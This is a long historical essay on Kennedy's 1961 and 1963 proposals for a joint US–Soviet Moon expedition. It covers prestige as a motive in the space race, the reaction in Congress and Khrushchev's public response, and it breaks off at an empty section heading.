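# Kennedy's joint Moon mission offers, Apollo–Soyuz and the sharing of prestige between rivals

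## Prestige in the space race, and what sharing it would mean

The space race was the contest between the United States and the Soviet Union to achieve major firsts in spaceflight. It began in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, and is best known for the American Moon landing in July 1969. The two countries also tried intermittently to work together. President John F. Kennedy proposed a joint Moon expedition in 1961 and again in 1963, but it never happened. In July 1975, an American Apollo and a Soviet Soyuz spacecraft docked in orbit. Besides scientific results, people who favoured such projects often hoped that a public joint achievement would make the rivals less hostile, since neither would have gained credit at the other's expense. Prestige-sharing is a short name for this arrangement, and the hope behind it depends on a view of what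 the two countries were competing for.

### From Sputnik to the Moon commitment

Sputnik weighed 184 pounds and carried a simple radio transmitter whose battery lasted three weeks. The political scientist Joslyn Barnhart writes in *Emerging Technologies, Prestige Motivations and the Dynamics of International Competition* (2022) that Soviet engineers put aside plans for a better-equipped satellite and built Sputnik in a month to launch before the Americans. People around the world picked up Sputnik's signal on their own radios.

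President Dwight Eisenhower and his officials learned little from Sputnik about Soviet military strength. Moscow had announced a working intercontinental missile 38 days earlier, and Eisenhower said publicly that the satellite added no threat. He may also have seen an advantage in it, because the Central Intelligence Agency was secretly developing reconnaissance satellites, and a Soviet craft that crossed foreign territory without protest set a legal precedent the Americans wanted. Barnhart points out that if security had been the only concern, there would have been little reason to launch the first American satellite.

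American standing abroad suffered after Sputnik. In European polls run by the US Information Agency, the government's overseas publicity arm, 59 percent of French respondents expected the Soviet Union to lead the world in science by 1970, while 18 percent named the United States. French support for neutrality in the Cold War rose from 39 to 57 percent in the year to October 1958, but the Fourth Republic fell during the same period, so Sputnik is unlikely to be the whole cause. Senator Lyndon Johnson, like many in Washington, concluded that countries would "tend to line up with the country they believe to be the leader." The American public was less alarmed than politicians claimed. One Gallup poll found that only half of Americans were surprised, and historians now think the panic was largely confined to the elite.

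Eisenhower disliked the idea of a race, which he called wasteful, and would have preferred to compete on the strength of the dollar or American farming. He gradually gave way, and in 1958 he backed the creation of NASA, the civilian space agency. *History of U.S.-Soviet Cooperation in Space*, a 1985 chapter by the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, notes that NASA's founding act called for both American leadership in space and cooperation with other nations. By the end of his term, Eisenhower had signed a policy paper warning that failing to match Soviet feats would make the United States look second best.

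On 12 April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first human in space, and within days a US-backed invasion of Cuba collapsed at the Bay of Pigs. In a memorandum of 20 April, quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *How the U.S. and the Soviet Union Made Unsuccessful Attempts to Collaborate*, Kennedy asked Johnson, now his vice-president, for a space programme "which promises dramatic results in which we could win." Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, advised that major feats in space brought prestige even when their scientific, commercial or military value was marginal. On 25 May Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade. At its height the space programme took more than 4 percent of the federal budget. In 1962 Kennedy told the head of NASA that he was "not that interested in space" and that the spending made sense only if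 the Americans arrived first. According to Smithsonian magazine, the winner might also sway the allegiance of countries aligned with neither side.

### Why one side's prestige can be the other's loss

Prestige is the standing that a state gains when others recognise its achievements. Barnhart locates it in "second-order beliefs", or beliefs about what other people believe. A state has prestige when people generally suppose that everyone else credits it with some admired quality. A secret achievement therefore earns none, and one that only specialists can follow earns little. Everyone could understand a man on the Moon, but American successes in meteorology and satellite instruments were harder to follow, which is why they did so little to repair the damage of Sputnik. Kennedy complained to his advisers about a 125-million-dollar particle accelerator at Stanford, an instrument in which the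 United States supposedly led the world, and admitted that he could not think what it was.

Much of prestige is also positional, because it depends on where a state stands relative to others. A feat that many countries have managed earns little prestige, and only one country can be first. Barnhart therefore treats prestige as zero-sum, but she notes that status can sometimes belong to a club, such as the nuclear powers, where a new member lowers the others' standing only a little. Two countries landing on the Moon together would have formed a club of two. Observers in Delhi or Jakarta could have thought more highly of both, without either pulling ahead of the other.

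That bargain appeals to a government when the money it would save is greater than the value it expects from racing. If a government values landing first at V, counts losing as an equal loss and puts its chance of winning at p, the race is worth pV − (1 − p)V, or (2p − 1)V. A joint landing gains it nothing against its rival but saves an amount of money, C, so it should prefer to share when C is greater than (2p − 1)V. At even odds any saving is enough. A government that puts its chances at 80 percent needs a saving of more than 0.6V, and one that expects to lose should want to share even if it saves nothing. So the side that believes itself ahead is harder to persuade, and two overconfident governments will race even when the saving would be enough for more pessimistic ones to cooperate. This calculation leaves out the standing both would gain with third countries, which favours sharing, and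 the fear of passing useful know-how to a rival, which weighs against it.

Some scholars would doubt that a leading state could want the bargain at all. Musgrave and Nexon, in *Defending Hierarchy from the Moon to the Indian Ocean*, compare Apollo with the treasure fleets of Ming China and argue that leading powers, worried about their legitimacy, spend heavily to dominate fields of great symbolic value even when they expect little military or economic return. If the United States funded Apollo to gain that dominance, sharing the landing would have defeated the purpose. Jonathan Mercer, whom Barnhart cites, argues instead that prestige is an illusion with little effect on a state's influence. On his view the United States would have lost almost nothing by sharing, but this would make leaders more willing to share only if they came to agree with him, and Kennedy plainly did not.

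### How a shared achievement might ease a rivalry

The most direct effect of sharing prestige would be to end a contest. In January 1961 Kennedy spoke of removing space projects "from the bitter and wasteful competition of the Cold War," and a joint landing would have done so for the most expensive of them. Whether it would also have made the two countries less hostile depends on what races for prestige do, which Barnhart leaves open. They may deepen mistrust and make misjudgement more likely, or they may be a fairly peaceful substitute for conflict, since a Moon rocket threatens nobody's territory. If they are a substitute, a government that abandons one may look for another outlet, which could be worse.

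Sharing could also work as recognition. Social identity theory is a psychological account of how people draw self-esteem from the groups they belong to. In *Quest for Status*, Deborah Welch Larson and Alexei Shevchenko apply it to states, which they argue seek recognition by emulating those above them, by competing with them, or by what they call creativity, roughly the search for a different field in which to excel. Their article *Shortcut to Greatness* (2003) explains Mikhail Gorbachev's turn to cooperation in the late 1980s as a way for the Soviet Union to claim greatness while it retreated, by promoting the principles of a new world order. If they are right, a joint flight offers a state that wants equal rank some of what it would otherwise compete for.

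Larson and Shevchenko's own later example shows how easily this fails. *Prestige Matters*, their policy brief for the journal International Security, recommends summits and strategic dialogues because these symbolise political equality between states. It also recounts how Russia shared intelligence with the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, let American aircraft cross its territory, and closed bases abroad, but Washington would not treat it as a partner. The partnership soon lapsed. Larson and Shevchenko blame the lack of recognition, but a clash of interests over Iraq and Russia's neighbours could also explain it. Kathryn Stoner raises a similar objection in *The Soviet Search for Recognition as a Superpower*, a Texas National Security Review roundtable on the historian Sergey Radchenko's account of Soviet leaders as thirsty for recognition. She argues that this account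 neglects American technological change and the failures of Soviet planning, which left Moscow unable to keep up. If material weakness drove Soviet policy, honours would have influenced it much less.

A third possibility is that cooperation creates contacts between engineers that may outlast the project and be useful in other business. To join two spacecraft, engineers must exchange drawings, agree on procedures and find out who on the other side can make decisions. American officials did hope that cooperation in space would spread to other areas. The obstacle on the Soviet side was secrecy. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's history, the Soviet Union drew no clear line between its military and civilian space programmes, so even routine data were sensitive. Trust between two teams of engineers also need not extend to the people who plan missile forces.

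A joint success on live television might also give leaders an achievement to defend at home. Barnhart observes that the fear of falling behind is easy to exploit in a democracy, and the Democrats did exploit it in the 1960 election. A joint success could give a president an answer to such attacks and a reason not to let relations collapse soon afterwards. But it could as easily let his opponents accuse him of paying for a rival's publicity, as critics of the 1975 flight did.

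### The rival readings, and how to tell them apart

A joint achievement may be only a symptom of better relations, though the argument so far assumes it helps cause them. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to fly together in 1972, when détente, the easing of their relations from about 1969 to the late 1970s, was well under way. For years, American officials had hoped that cooperation in space would lead to understanding elsewhere, while Soviet officials had insisted on settling disarmament and other large questions first. In a 1976 Soviet account quoted in the Office of Technology Assessment's history, G. S. Khozin wrote that better political relations had made it possible to expand joint work. Space also seems to have mirrored the relationship for Americans. *Reds in Space* (Ellis 2018) finds that long after the Moon landings, American talk about the Soviet programme still reflected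 hopes and fears about the superpowers' future.

Cooperation can also be read as another form of publicity. The first full statement of American space policy after Sputnik called certain joint activities desirable on "scientific, political and psychological" grounds. *The Development of International Space Cooperation*, a chapter from a NASA documentary history, reprints part of that statement. Joseph Whelan's study for the US Congress, *1976-1980 Soviet Political Uses of Space*, concluded that the Soviet Union seemed to have used every chance to turn space to political advantage. On this reading, the two sides still compete while they cooperate, over who made the generous offer, who refused it, and who looked like the better partner on television.

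The contest may instead move elsewhere. Arms control offers a close parallel. In May 1972, the month of the space agreement, the two countries signed SALT I, a far stronger restraint than a joint space mission. It froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles but set no limit on bombers or on the number of warheads a missile could carry. *Soviet Missile and Space Programs in the President's Daily Brief* (David, 2016) records that the Soviet Union began deploying a new generation of missiles in the mid-1970s, and the United States already had several hundred missiles with three separately aimed warheads each.

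The first thing to check in comparing these readings is the order of events. If a thaw produced the project, relations should have improved in weightier matters, such as arms talks, before anyone signed for the joint flight. The order cannot settle the question, though, because a project can result from a thaw and still help to prolong it. Periods of worse relations are more informative. If the work built trust or gave leaders something worth defending, some of it should have survived quarrels over other matters, or officials should have used their contacts to contain those quarrels. If it was only a by-product of the thaw, it should have ended when relations soured. Between 1972 and 1974 the two governments signed eleven agreements on scientific and technical cooperation, including one on housing, which allows a rough comparison. If shared prestige made a difference, cooperation in space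 should have held up better than cooperation on housing.

Testing the other readings requires different evidence. Private papers would show whether officials valued the technical exchange or only the ceremony, and foreign opinion polls would show whether third countries gave credit to both sides. Displacement should be visible in budgets and weapons programmes as effort moving from one field to another. Leaders' arguments at home also matter, because a success that nobody cites when a treaty is in trouble has not given anyone much to defend.

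Even good evidence of these kinds would be subject to selection bias. Governments take up joint projects when they already expect to get along, so the projects that happened will tend to look successful at first, whatever they contributed. The offers that came to nothing are therefore useful evidence too. In the summer of 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct communications link and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. They had no joint Moon expedition in prospect, so a thaw can begin without one.

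## Kennedy's offers of a joint Moon expedition, 1961–1963

During the 1960 campaign Kennedy wrote in the trade magazine *Missiles and Rockets* that the United States was in a "strategic space race" with the Soviet Union and was losing it. But once in office, he began by offering to cooperate. Watanabe (2009), in *The Kennedy Administration and Project Apollo*, links this offer to Jerome Wiesner, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who became Kennedy's science adviser. In a report on space that he gave Kennedy ten days before the inauguration, Wiesner listed prestige, security and international cooperation as the main reasons for a space programme, and wrote that science and technology alone could not justify a crash effort to put a man into orbit.

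### The first overtures and the Vienna summit

Kennedy's early proposals were modest. In his inaugural address he invited the Soviet Union to explore the stars with the United States, and ten days later he suggested joint work on weather forecasting, communications satellites and probes to Mars and Venus. Smithsonian magazine's *Imagining a World Where Soviets and Americans Joined Hands on the Moon* quotes him telling Congress that the Americans led in the science of space and the Soviets in lifting heavy loads into orbit. If so, each side had something the other lacked. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, replied in February that a disarmament settlement would create the right conditions for working together in space.

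Kennedy still asked Wiesner for a concrete plan. From February to April the President's Science Advisory Committee, which Wiesner chaired, examined the options. On the day of Gagarin's flight Kennedy sent Khrushchev a telegram of congratulation, published by the National Security Archive (2021), hoping that in exploring space "our nations can work together." Wiesner finished his report in April, but the flight and the failed invasion of Cuba distracted the White House, and Kennedy did not receive it until 16 May. By then he had settled on a Moon landing, and he used the report to find out whether the Soviet Union might join in. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, raised cooperation with the Soviet foreign minister on 20 May. Over the next four days Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, met three times with Georgi Bolshakov, a Soviet intelligence officer at the embassy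 in Washington. According to Watanabe, the president concluded from these talks that Moscow did not intend to agree on anything, including space.

Kennedy announced the Moon goal to Congress on 25 May. The same day, according to Smithsonian magazine, he told advisers to let Moscow choose how closely the two countries would work together and on how much. On 3 June, at his only summit with Khrushchev, in Vienna, he proposed that the two countries go to the Moon together. Accounts of the reply differ slightly. Watanabe, citing the American minutes, writes that Khrushchev accepted on the first day and declined on the second because of disarmament. According to Smithsonian magazine, Khrushchev first refused, then said "Why not?", and only afterwards brought up disarmament. In both accounts, his final answer was the one he had given in February.

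Kennedy kept the exchange quiet. When he briefed congressional leaders on the summit on 6 June, he spoke at length about Laos, nuclear testing and Berlin, but the State Department's published record of the meeting contains nothing about the Moon. Lyndon Johnson, who had gathered support for the landing in Congress a month earlier, was in the room. The public did not learn of the Vienna offer until September 1963. This secrecy is evidence against the view that Kennedy made his offers for publicity, because an offer the public did not know about could not make him look generous. Watanabe explains the offer as an attempt to limit the damage Kennedy feared Apollo would do to relations with Moscow. The timing also made the offer easier to make, because NASA had spent little on the landing and Congress could not object without knowing about the offer.

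The rest of the Vienna talks suggest why Khrushchev would have found the offer hard to accept. He told Kennedy that international inspection of a nuclear test ban would amount to espionage until both sides had accepted general disarmament. Two days after the congressional briefing, the State Department advised American diplomats that secrecy was evidently still strategically important to the Soviets. Engineers planning a joint landing would have had to learn a good deal about each other's rockets, which were closely related to missiles.

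### Smaller steps, and a rumour from Moscow

After John Glenn became the first American to orbit the Earth in February 1962, Khrushchev congratulated Kennedy and wrote that science would benefit if the two countries pooled their efforts. Kennedy ordered his officials to prepare proposals. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, urged NASA to "go a little out of their way to find good projects," because there were political advantages in seeming forthcoming, according to a note to the State Department's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 129*. In March Kennedy sent Khrushchev a list that included a joint weather satellite system, shared tracking stations and an exchange of data on space medicine. For the Moon, it proposed only unmanned exploration. These letters led to the data-exchange accord that Hugh Dryden of NASA and Anatoly Blagonravov of the Soviet Academy of Sciences reached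 that June.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 strengthened Kennedy's interest in both competition and cooperation. At a White House meeting in November, James Webb, the head of NASA, argued that the United States might have fared worse over Cuba if Glenn's flight had not demonstrated its technical ability. Kennedy agreed, and called Apollo "the dramatic evidence that we're preeminent in space." That month, Kennedy's adviser John McCloy and a Soviet envoy, Georgy Zhukov, discussed what might follow a settlement of the crisis. Zhukov reported to Moscow that McCloy had mentioned a halt to nuclear tests, a ban on military uses of space and a joint space mission, possibly to Venus.

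In the summer of 1963 a rumour spread that the Soviet Union had dropped out of the Moon race. It came from Sir Bernard Lovell, director of the Jodrell Bank radio telescope in England, who had just toured Soviet observatories. Apollo Explorer's *The Partnership*, a copy of NASA's history of the Apollo–Soyuz project, reprints parts of his letter to Dryden. Mstislav Keldysh, president of the Soviet Academy, had told Lovell that his scientists saw no immediate way to shield cosmonauts from solar outbursts, no economical way to launch enough material for a useful stay and a safe return, and no scientific task that instruments could not do more cheaply. Keldysh added that scientists of all nations might first agree on the reasons for sending people. Dryden took this for propaganda, since it would have submitted the American programme, but not the Soviet one, to an international panel.

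On 17 July 1963, reporters asked Kennedy whether Apollo would continue if the Soviets dropped out of the Moon race. He said it should, because the "capacity to dominate space" that a Moon flight would demonstrate was essential to the United States as a leading power. Two months later he asked the United Nations why the flight should be a national competition.

### The speech of 20 September 1963

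In early September, Blagonravov suggested to Dryden that once both nations had landed instruments on the Moon, they should begin to discuss cooperating on a manned landing. The Space Review's *Rolling the dice on Apollo* describes this as a written message in one place and a conversation in another. NASA's history places the exchange at a lunch in New York and cites a memorandum that Dryden wrote for his files on 17 September, so it was probably a spoken remark. The suggestion was a real shift, because the Soviet side had until then put disarmament first, but the condition was demanding, as neither country managed a soft landing with instruments until early 1966.

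Newspapers reported the lunch, and on 17 September Robert Gilruth, who directed NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston, gave a speech that reporters took as a rebuff. He told the National Rocket Club that he would welcome a look behind the scenes in the Soviet Union, but of combining the two countries' equipment he said, "I tremble at the thought of the integration problems." American engineers already had trouble matching the hundreds of electrical and mechanical connections between rockets and spacecraft built by American firms.

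The next morning Bundy told Kennedy in a memorandum that the administration could either press for cooperation or keep using the Soviet effort to spur its own. "If we cooperate, the pressure comes off," he wrote, and the White House could argue that its crash effort of 1961 and 1962 had made the Soviets willing to cooperate. Kennedy then told Webb he was thinking of pursuing cooperation as part of a wider attempt to bring the two countries closer, and asked whether Webb was "sufficiently in control to prevent my being undercut in NASA." In an interview nine years later, Webb recalled that Kennedy had been informing him of a decision, not asking for advice. Late on the 19th Bundy telephoned to say that the subject would be in the speech, and Webb ordered the NASA centres to make no comment.

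In his 1965 memoir *A Thousand Days*, quoted in The Space Review, the speechwriter Arthur Schlesinger described how the idea got into the draft. He had been looking for a dramatic offer to Moscow and disliked the suggestions he had received. A joint Moon flight seemed to him tangible, good politics and likely to save both countries money, so he thought "what the hell" and wrote it in on speculation. He had forgotten that Kennedy had already proposed it in Vienna, and Kennedy's quick approval surprised him. Watanabe adds that Kennedy had hoped to tell the Assembly that the Senate had ratified the ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, but the vote was behind schedule and he needed other news for the speech. That November, The Harvard Crimson (1963) repeated the journalist John Finney's report that the proposal dated from the day before the speech. Given what Bundy and Kennedy were discussing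 on the 18th, this can be true only of the final decision to include it.

Kennedy told the UN General Assembly that there was "room for new cooperation" in space, including "a joint expedition to the moon." He asked why the two countries should duplicate so much research, construction and expense, and said they should "explore whether the scientists and astronauts of our two countries" could work together. He hoped that they might send "the representatives of all of our countries" to the Moon that decade.

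In the speech, Kennedy committed the United States to very little. He promised only to explore the possibility of a joint expedition, and he warned that cooperation would need long and careful negotiation. He did not say who would build the rocket or the lander, whether an American and a Russian would step out together, or what would happen to Apollo in the meantime. He also did not give up the 1970 deadline. The wording was so loose that an exchange of tracking data could have met it about as well as a mixed crew.

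NASA officials immediately took the narrower meaning. Robert Seamans, the agency's third-ranking official, told reporters in Houston that day that there was plenty of room to exchange scientific and tracking data, but no plan to fly cosmonauts on Apollo. George Mueller, who ran manned spaceflight, compared the idea to Antarctica, where scientists from both countries worked in the same region but "got there in different ships." Both men were describing parallel cooperation, in which each side builds and runs its own part and shares the results.

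### Why Kennedy made the offer

In 1961 the Soviet Union was ahead, and doubt about winning would have been reason enough for Kennedy to offer a joint expedition. By September 1963, when he renewed the offer, he was spending billions of dollars a year on the race, and if Lovell was right, the Soviet Union might not even have been competing. The renewed offer is therefore harder to explain, and contemporaries and historians have given several accounts of it.

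Many observers at the time thought Kennedy made the offer for financial reasons. He had asked for $5.7 billion for NASA for the coming year, and Congress was clearly going to approve less. Senator William Fulbright said that results from the Moon were "remote and incalculable" while the need for schools and jobs was pressing. The Harvard Crimson, reporting his remarks in October, put the cost of the landing at $20 billion and suggested that the United States faced an empty victory because the Soviets were unwilling to compete. In *John F. Kennedy's Space Legacy and Its Lessons for Today*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, John Logsdon, the leading historian of Kennedy's space policy, accepts that the rising cost and the many critics bothered the president.

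It is much less clear that a joint landing would have saved money. Alton Frye, an analyst at RAND, a research institute that did much of its work for the US military, examined the offer in a talk two months after the speech and then in *The proposal for a joint lunar expedition* (RAND, 1964). According to The Space Review's summary of the paper, he concluded that truly combining the hardware would cost more in the long run and delay the landing until well into the 1970s. Schlesinger, who added the idea to the speech on speculation, does not seem to have based the saving he expected on an estimate. Kennedy may still have believed a joint landing would save money, and he complained to the Assembly about duplicated spending.

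The schedule gave Kennedy another reason. Gemini, the two-man programme that was to prepare astronauts for Apollo, had slipped by more than a year, and The Harvard Crimson thought 1971 a more realistic landing date than 1970. If the United States was going to miss his deadline, a joint project would have given him an honourable excuse. Aviation Week's *The U.S.-Russian Moon Landing That Never Happened (1963)* quotes the magazine's correspondent, who reported that most observers saw the offer either as such an excuse or as a sign that the country would no longer pay for Apollo. The best evidence for the first reading is Bundy's remark about the pressure coming off, made inside the White House two days before the speech. But Bundy was setting out an option for the president, and Kennedy kept the phrase "in this decade" in the speech.

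In a 1989 doctoral thesis, Giles Alston argued against both explanations by looking at how Kennedy handled Congress. Nobody told the committee chairmen who funded Apollo that the offer was coming. Alston reasoned that a president worried about their support would have prepared them, so Kennedy cannot have thought the programme was in danger. This inference is weaker than it looks. The decision was made in two days and kept from most of NASA, which left little time to consult anyone, and an administration can be anxious about a budget and still handle the committee badly. Alston is more convincing when he argues that Kennedy had long seen the space programme chiefly as an instrument of foreign policy and was willing to trade the lunar goal for gains in the Cold War.

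Other scholars describe Kennedy similarly. Garber notes in *Multiple Means to an End* that since 1970 most social scientists have treated the Moon decision as a pragmatic choice to compete for prestige, and Arms Control Wonk (2012) sums up Logsdon's Kennedy as a pragmatic Cold Warrior with no great vision of space. If they are right, his July press conference and September speech are easier to reconcile. He valued Apollo as a way to strengthen the American position in the world, and by September he thought that offering to share it might help more than using it as a threat.

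Logsdon's book *John F. Kennedy and the Race to the Moon* links the timing of the 1963 offer to the "strategy for peace" that Kennedy had announced in June, after the Cuban missile crisis. The ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, signed in August, was the strategy's first result, and a joint Moon programme was to be the next. Frye, who could not see the internal papers, reached much the same view from public sources. He pointed to the test ban and to recent Soviet concessions in talks about weapons in space, and supposed that Kennedy saw a rare opening. If Webb remembered correctly, Kennedy gave him the same reason in private. Had Kennedy been seeking budget relief, I would expect him to have mentioned that to Webb, who ran NASA.

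Kennedy may never have expected the Soviets to accept. American Spacecraft's *The Kennedy Perspective on Space* describes how he stood to gain from offering cooperation whatever the reply. A refusal would make him look like the statesman and suggest that the Soviet Union wanted space for itself, while by accepting, Khrushchev would tacitly recognise the United States as an equal when it was still behind. Wiesner reasoned similarly on 29 October 1963, after Khrushchev had said that his country had no present plans to send cosmonauts to the Moon. Wiesner proposed that Soviet unmanned craft scout and carry supplies for an American landing, which would leave Apollo intact. Even if the Soviets refused, he wrote, the offer would have shown American sincerity.

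Such calculations do not prove that the offer was a sham, since a negotiator can want an agreement and also prepare for a refusal. Logsdon calls Kennedy "quite serious." The private approach in Vienna supports this view, as does Kennedy's order to NASA on 12 November 1963 to work up specific proposals, despite the poor reaction at home. Smithsonian magazine's essay on the imagined joint landing concludes, more sceptically, that he would have pushed harder only if it had been politically expedient. Both judgements could be right. The thaw is the best-supported motive, and the cost and the delays probably led him to underestimate the offer's drawbacks.

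### What Frye thought the bargain was worth

Frye considered what the two countries could have done together, as well as the question of motive. The Soviet Union could have tracked American spacecraft over its territory. Its cosmonauts had logged 380 hours in space, compared with slightly more than 50 for the Americans, so its engineers might have helped with life support. If Soviet instruments had reached the Moon first, their data would have been useful to NASA. Frye called the popular idea of putting an American spacecraft on top of a Soviet rocket "simplistic."

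Frye also saw that the Americans would start out knowing less about the Soviet programme than the Soviets knew about theirs. Soviet analysts could learn what American industry had to offer from advertisements and technical reports in the professional press, while Americans knew too little about the Soviet programme to judge what it might contribute. Frye warned that without early, detailed talks about the Soviet contribution, the joint project would be an American one with minor Soviet additions. He thought it unlikely that the Soviets would welcome negotiations just to slow Apollo down and then race ahead, since he saw no sign of a large Soviet landing effort, but he advised caution.

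Frye concluded that cooperation made sense only as politics and "must be judged as such." He thought the United States should be ready to explore "trading prestige and other political values expected from the lunar mission" for greater security, preferably through formal agreements to keep offensive weapons out of space. Kennedy had spoken to the Assembly as if a shared landing would be good in itself, while Frye wanted the Soviet Union to accept arms control in return for its share of the credit.

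### The reaction in Congress

The offer did most harm among Apollo's supporters. Olin Teague, a Texas Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on manned spaceflight, wrote to Kennedy on 23 September to ask whether he was abandoning the national goal of a landing within the decade. The White House sent Teague a copy of a letter from Kennedy to Albert Thomas, another Texas Democrat, whose subcommittee controlled NASA's funding. Kennedy wrote that Apollo and his readiness to cooperate were "mutually supporting elements of a single policy," that a strong American programme let him make such offers without seeming weak, and that cooperation was one more reason to press on with Apollo. Teague was not satisfied, and told his staff, "I'd just as soon attempt to cooperate with any rattlesnake in Texas."

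Kennedy's argument to Thomas was reasonable, but it did not resolve the two men's difficulty, which was that they had voted for Apollo, and asked colleagues to vote for it, in order to beat the Russians. In the spring of 1961 Johnson had held large meetings with officials and members of Congress to build agreement before Kennedy announced the Moon landing goal. The White House did nothing similar in 1963, and its allies learned at the same time as everyone else that the programme's purpose might have changed. Webb had not opposed the offer when he heard of it, but he had worried that nobody had told Congress.

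The trade press was also hostile. Robert Hotz, editor of Aviation Week, complained in an editorial titled "Kennedy's Space Boomerang" that the president was losing support for Apollo and slowing its technical momentum. He also thought the Soviets would give little in return, arguing that they had learned a great deal from international meetings on space technology and contributed almost nothing. An aerospace official told the magazine that security ruled out joint launches.

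At about this time Thomas's subcommittee came within one vote of cutting NASA's budget to $4.2 billion, about a quarter less than Kennedy had requested. NASA ended up with roughly $5.2 billion. It is uncertain how much of this the speech caused. Frye noted that talk of cooperation weakened the president's case for the money, which seems right, but criticism of Apollo's cost had been growing since early 1962. According to NASA's history, the rumour that the Soviets had left the race led to substantial cuts. Members of Congress who wanted to spend less could cite both the rumour and the talk of cooperation that autumn.

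The restriction that Congress wrote into NASA's funding law in December is much easier to trace to the speech. Watanabe credits it to Thomas Pelly, a Republican representative. It barred NASA from using any of the money for "participating in a manned lunar landing to be carried out jointly" with another country "without consent of the Congress." The clause applied only to landings with people on board, although some later accounts describe it as a ban on paying for any international Moon programme. NASA could still exchange data, share tracking or coordinate unmanned probes. The clause covered every other country, not just the Soviet Union. Johnson, by then president, called it unnecessary and undesirable, but Congress kept it in NASA's funding acts through fiscal year 1966. Any American negotiator who discussed a joint landing in those years would therefore have had to admit that the president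 could not promise one.

### Etzioni's "Kennedy experiment"

In "The Kennedy Experiment," published in the Western Political Quarterly in 1967, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni read the offer as one of a series of gestures by which Kennedy reduced tension with the Soviet Union in 1963. This resembles a strategy that the psychologist Charles Osgood had proposed shortly before. One side takes a small conciliatory step on its own, announces it in advance as part of a deliberate policy and invites the other to respond. If the rival responds, the next step can be bigger. Otherwise, the first side can withdraw the step without much loss, though Osgood wanted it to persist for some time before giving up.

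An article from Harvard's Belfer Center argues that this approach worked in 1963. Kennedy halted nuclear testing, the Soviet Union followed, and the halt led directly to the test ban treaty. The two sides also made reciprocal cuts in military budgets, production of nuclear weapons material and troops in central Europe. The article faults Etzioni for overlooking steps that continued under Johnson.

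The Moon offer resembles these measures in that Kennedy made it in public, presented it as part of a new approach to the Cold War, and plainly hoped for an answer. But when he stopped testing, the Soviets could observe this and match it by stopping too. In September he only proposed talks. Khrushchev could reciprocate only by agreeing to negotiate over a project that involved his most secret industry, and he did not do so publicly. The offer also came too late to explain the year's best-known successes. Before Kennedy spoke, the two governments had agreed on the direct communications link and signed the test ban, and the Soviets had made the concessions on weapons in space that encouraged Frye. The offer seems more like a product of the thaw than one of its causes.

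The strategy also requires that a gesture can be withdrawn with little harm, and this one could not be. Kennedy had begun to reassure Congress within three days, and Congress went on to restrict what his successor could do. A defender of Etzioni could fairly reply that a single step should not be judged apart from the series, which Kennedy's assassination on 22 November cut short. But the steps that plausibly reduced tension were the ones that Moscow answered. Any claim that the Moon offer reduced tension has to rest on what Khrushchev thought of it in private, and the main witness to that is his son.

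## The Soviet response, and how the offer lapsed

Decades after the speech, Khrushchev's son Sergei said that his father had decided shortly before the assassination to accept Kennedy's offer. Soviet officials gave no public sign of this that autumn.

### What Moscow said in public

Smith (1963), in *Russ praise president's U.N. speech*, reported for the UPI news agency that Soviet delegates at the United Nations "seemed delighted" on the day of the speech. Andrei Gromyko, the foreign minister, called the speech "very good" and "conciliatory", and the Soviet ambassador to the UN called it "excellent." But the speech covered much besides the Moon. The day before, Gromyko had proposed an agreement to keep nuclear weapons off spacecraft, and Kennedy accepted talks on it. Gromyko therefore had reason to be pleased whatever he thought of a joint expedition, and Smith quoted no Soviet official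 on the expedition.

Moscow then let the subject drop. The Space Review describes the public Soviet response as "relative indifference." Five weeks later, on 25 October, Khrushchev received more than 50 foreign journalists in the Kremlin and answered questions they had submitted in advance. Leopoldo Pinzón Vargas, from Colombia, asked whether Soviet cosmonauts would fly to the Moon in the fairly near future. Khrushchev's full answer is in the transcript, *Беседа товарища Н. С. Хрущева с участниками Третьей Всемирной встречи журналистов* (1963), which Zaria Vostoka, the Georgian Communist Party's Russian-language daily, printed two days later.

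Khrushchev said that a journey to the Moon would be very interesting, but he could not say when it would be possible. "At present we are not planning flights by cosmonauts to the Moon," he said, although Soviet scientists were doing the necessary research. He had read that the Americans wanted to land a man by 1970, and he wished them success. The Soviet Union would watch how they landed and, above all, how they took off again and got home, and would learn from their experience. It did not want to compete in sending people to the Moon "without careful preparation", since that could cost lives. He repeated a Soviet joke that anyone who could not stand life on Earth was welcome to fly to the Moon, and said that a successful flight would take a great deal of work.

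Khrushchev's statement ruled out very little. He was describing present plans and rejecting a hasty race. He did not mention Kennedy's offer, and Pinzón Vargas had not asked about it. Western reports made the statement sound more final. The English text on Realtime1960s, a website that retells the decade's news by date, lacks the sentence about Soviet scientists working on the problem. The site also wrongly reports that Khrushchev ruled out a joint flight.

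The CIA's *Khrushchev's Press Conference on 25 October 1963* (1963), written three days later, warned that Khrushchev's words "hardly warrant" the news agencies' claim that he had "withdrawn" from the Moon race, but the analysts thought a landing programme might have lost out to his economic priorities. After a bad harvest he was buying 6.8 million tonnes of wheat from Canada, and he told the journalists that the chemical industry might need about 20 billion roubles over the next seven years. The analysts also noticed that his remarks closely matched the views that Keldysh, the Academy's president, had given in July, so he was probably repeating a position that Soviet officials already held.

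Few people in Washington made these distinctions. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Moon Race Withdrawal Worries Congressmen*, Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader in the Senate, said Khrushchev had given Apollo's opponents new ammunition, while NASA said its schedule would not change. The Harvard Crimson reported that the administration dismissed the statement as a ploy to slow the Americans down. The Crimson thought officials wanted to keep talking about a race whatever the Soviets intended.

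Later research suggests that Khrushchev's statement was accurate but incomplete. According to the historian Asif Siddiqi, whom The Space Review consulted, the Soviet Union began building a huge launch facility for a new rocket, the N-1, in the spring of 1963, without a clear plan for using it. That summer Sergei Korolev, the chief designer behind Sputnik, had his engineers study lunar exploration. Through the autumn they refined a plan for a crewed landing, known as L3. But the Soviet government did not approve a landing until August 1964.

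### Why Khrushchev held back

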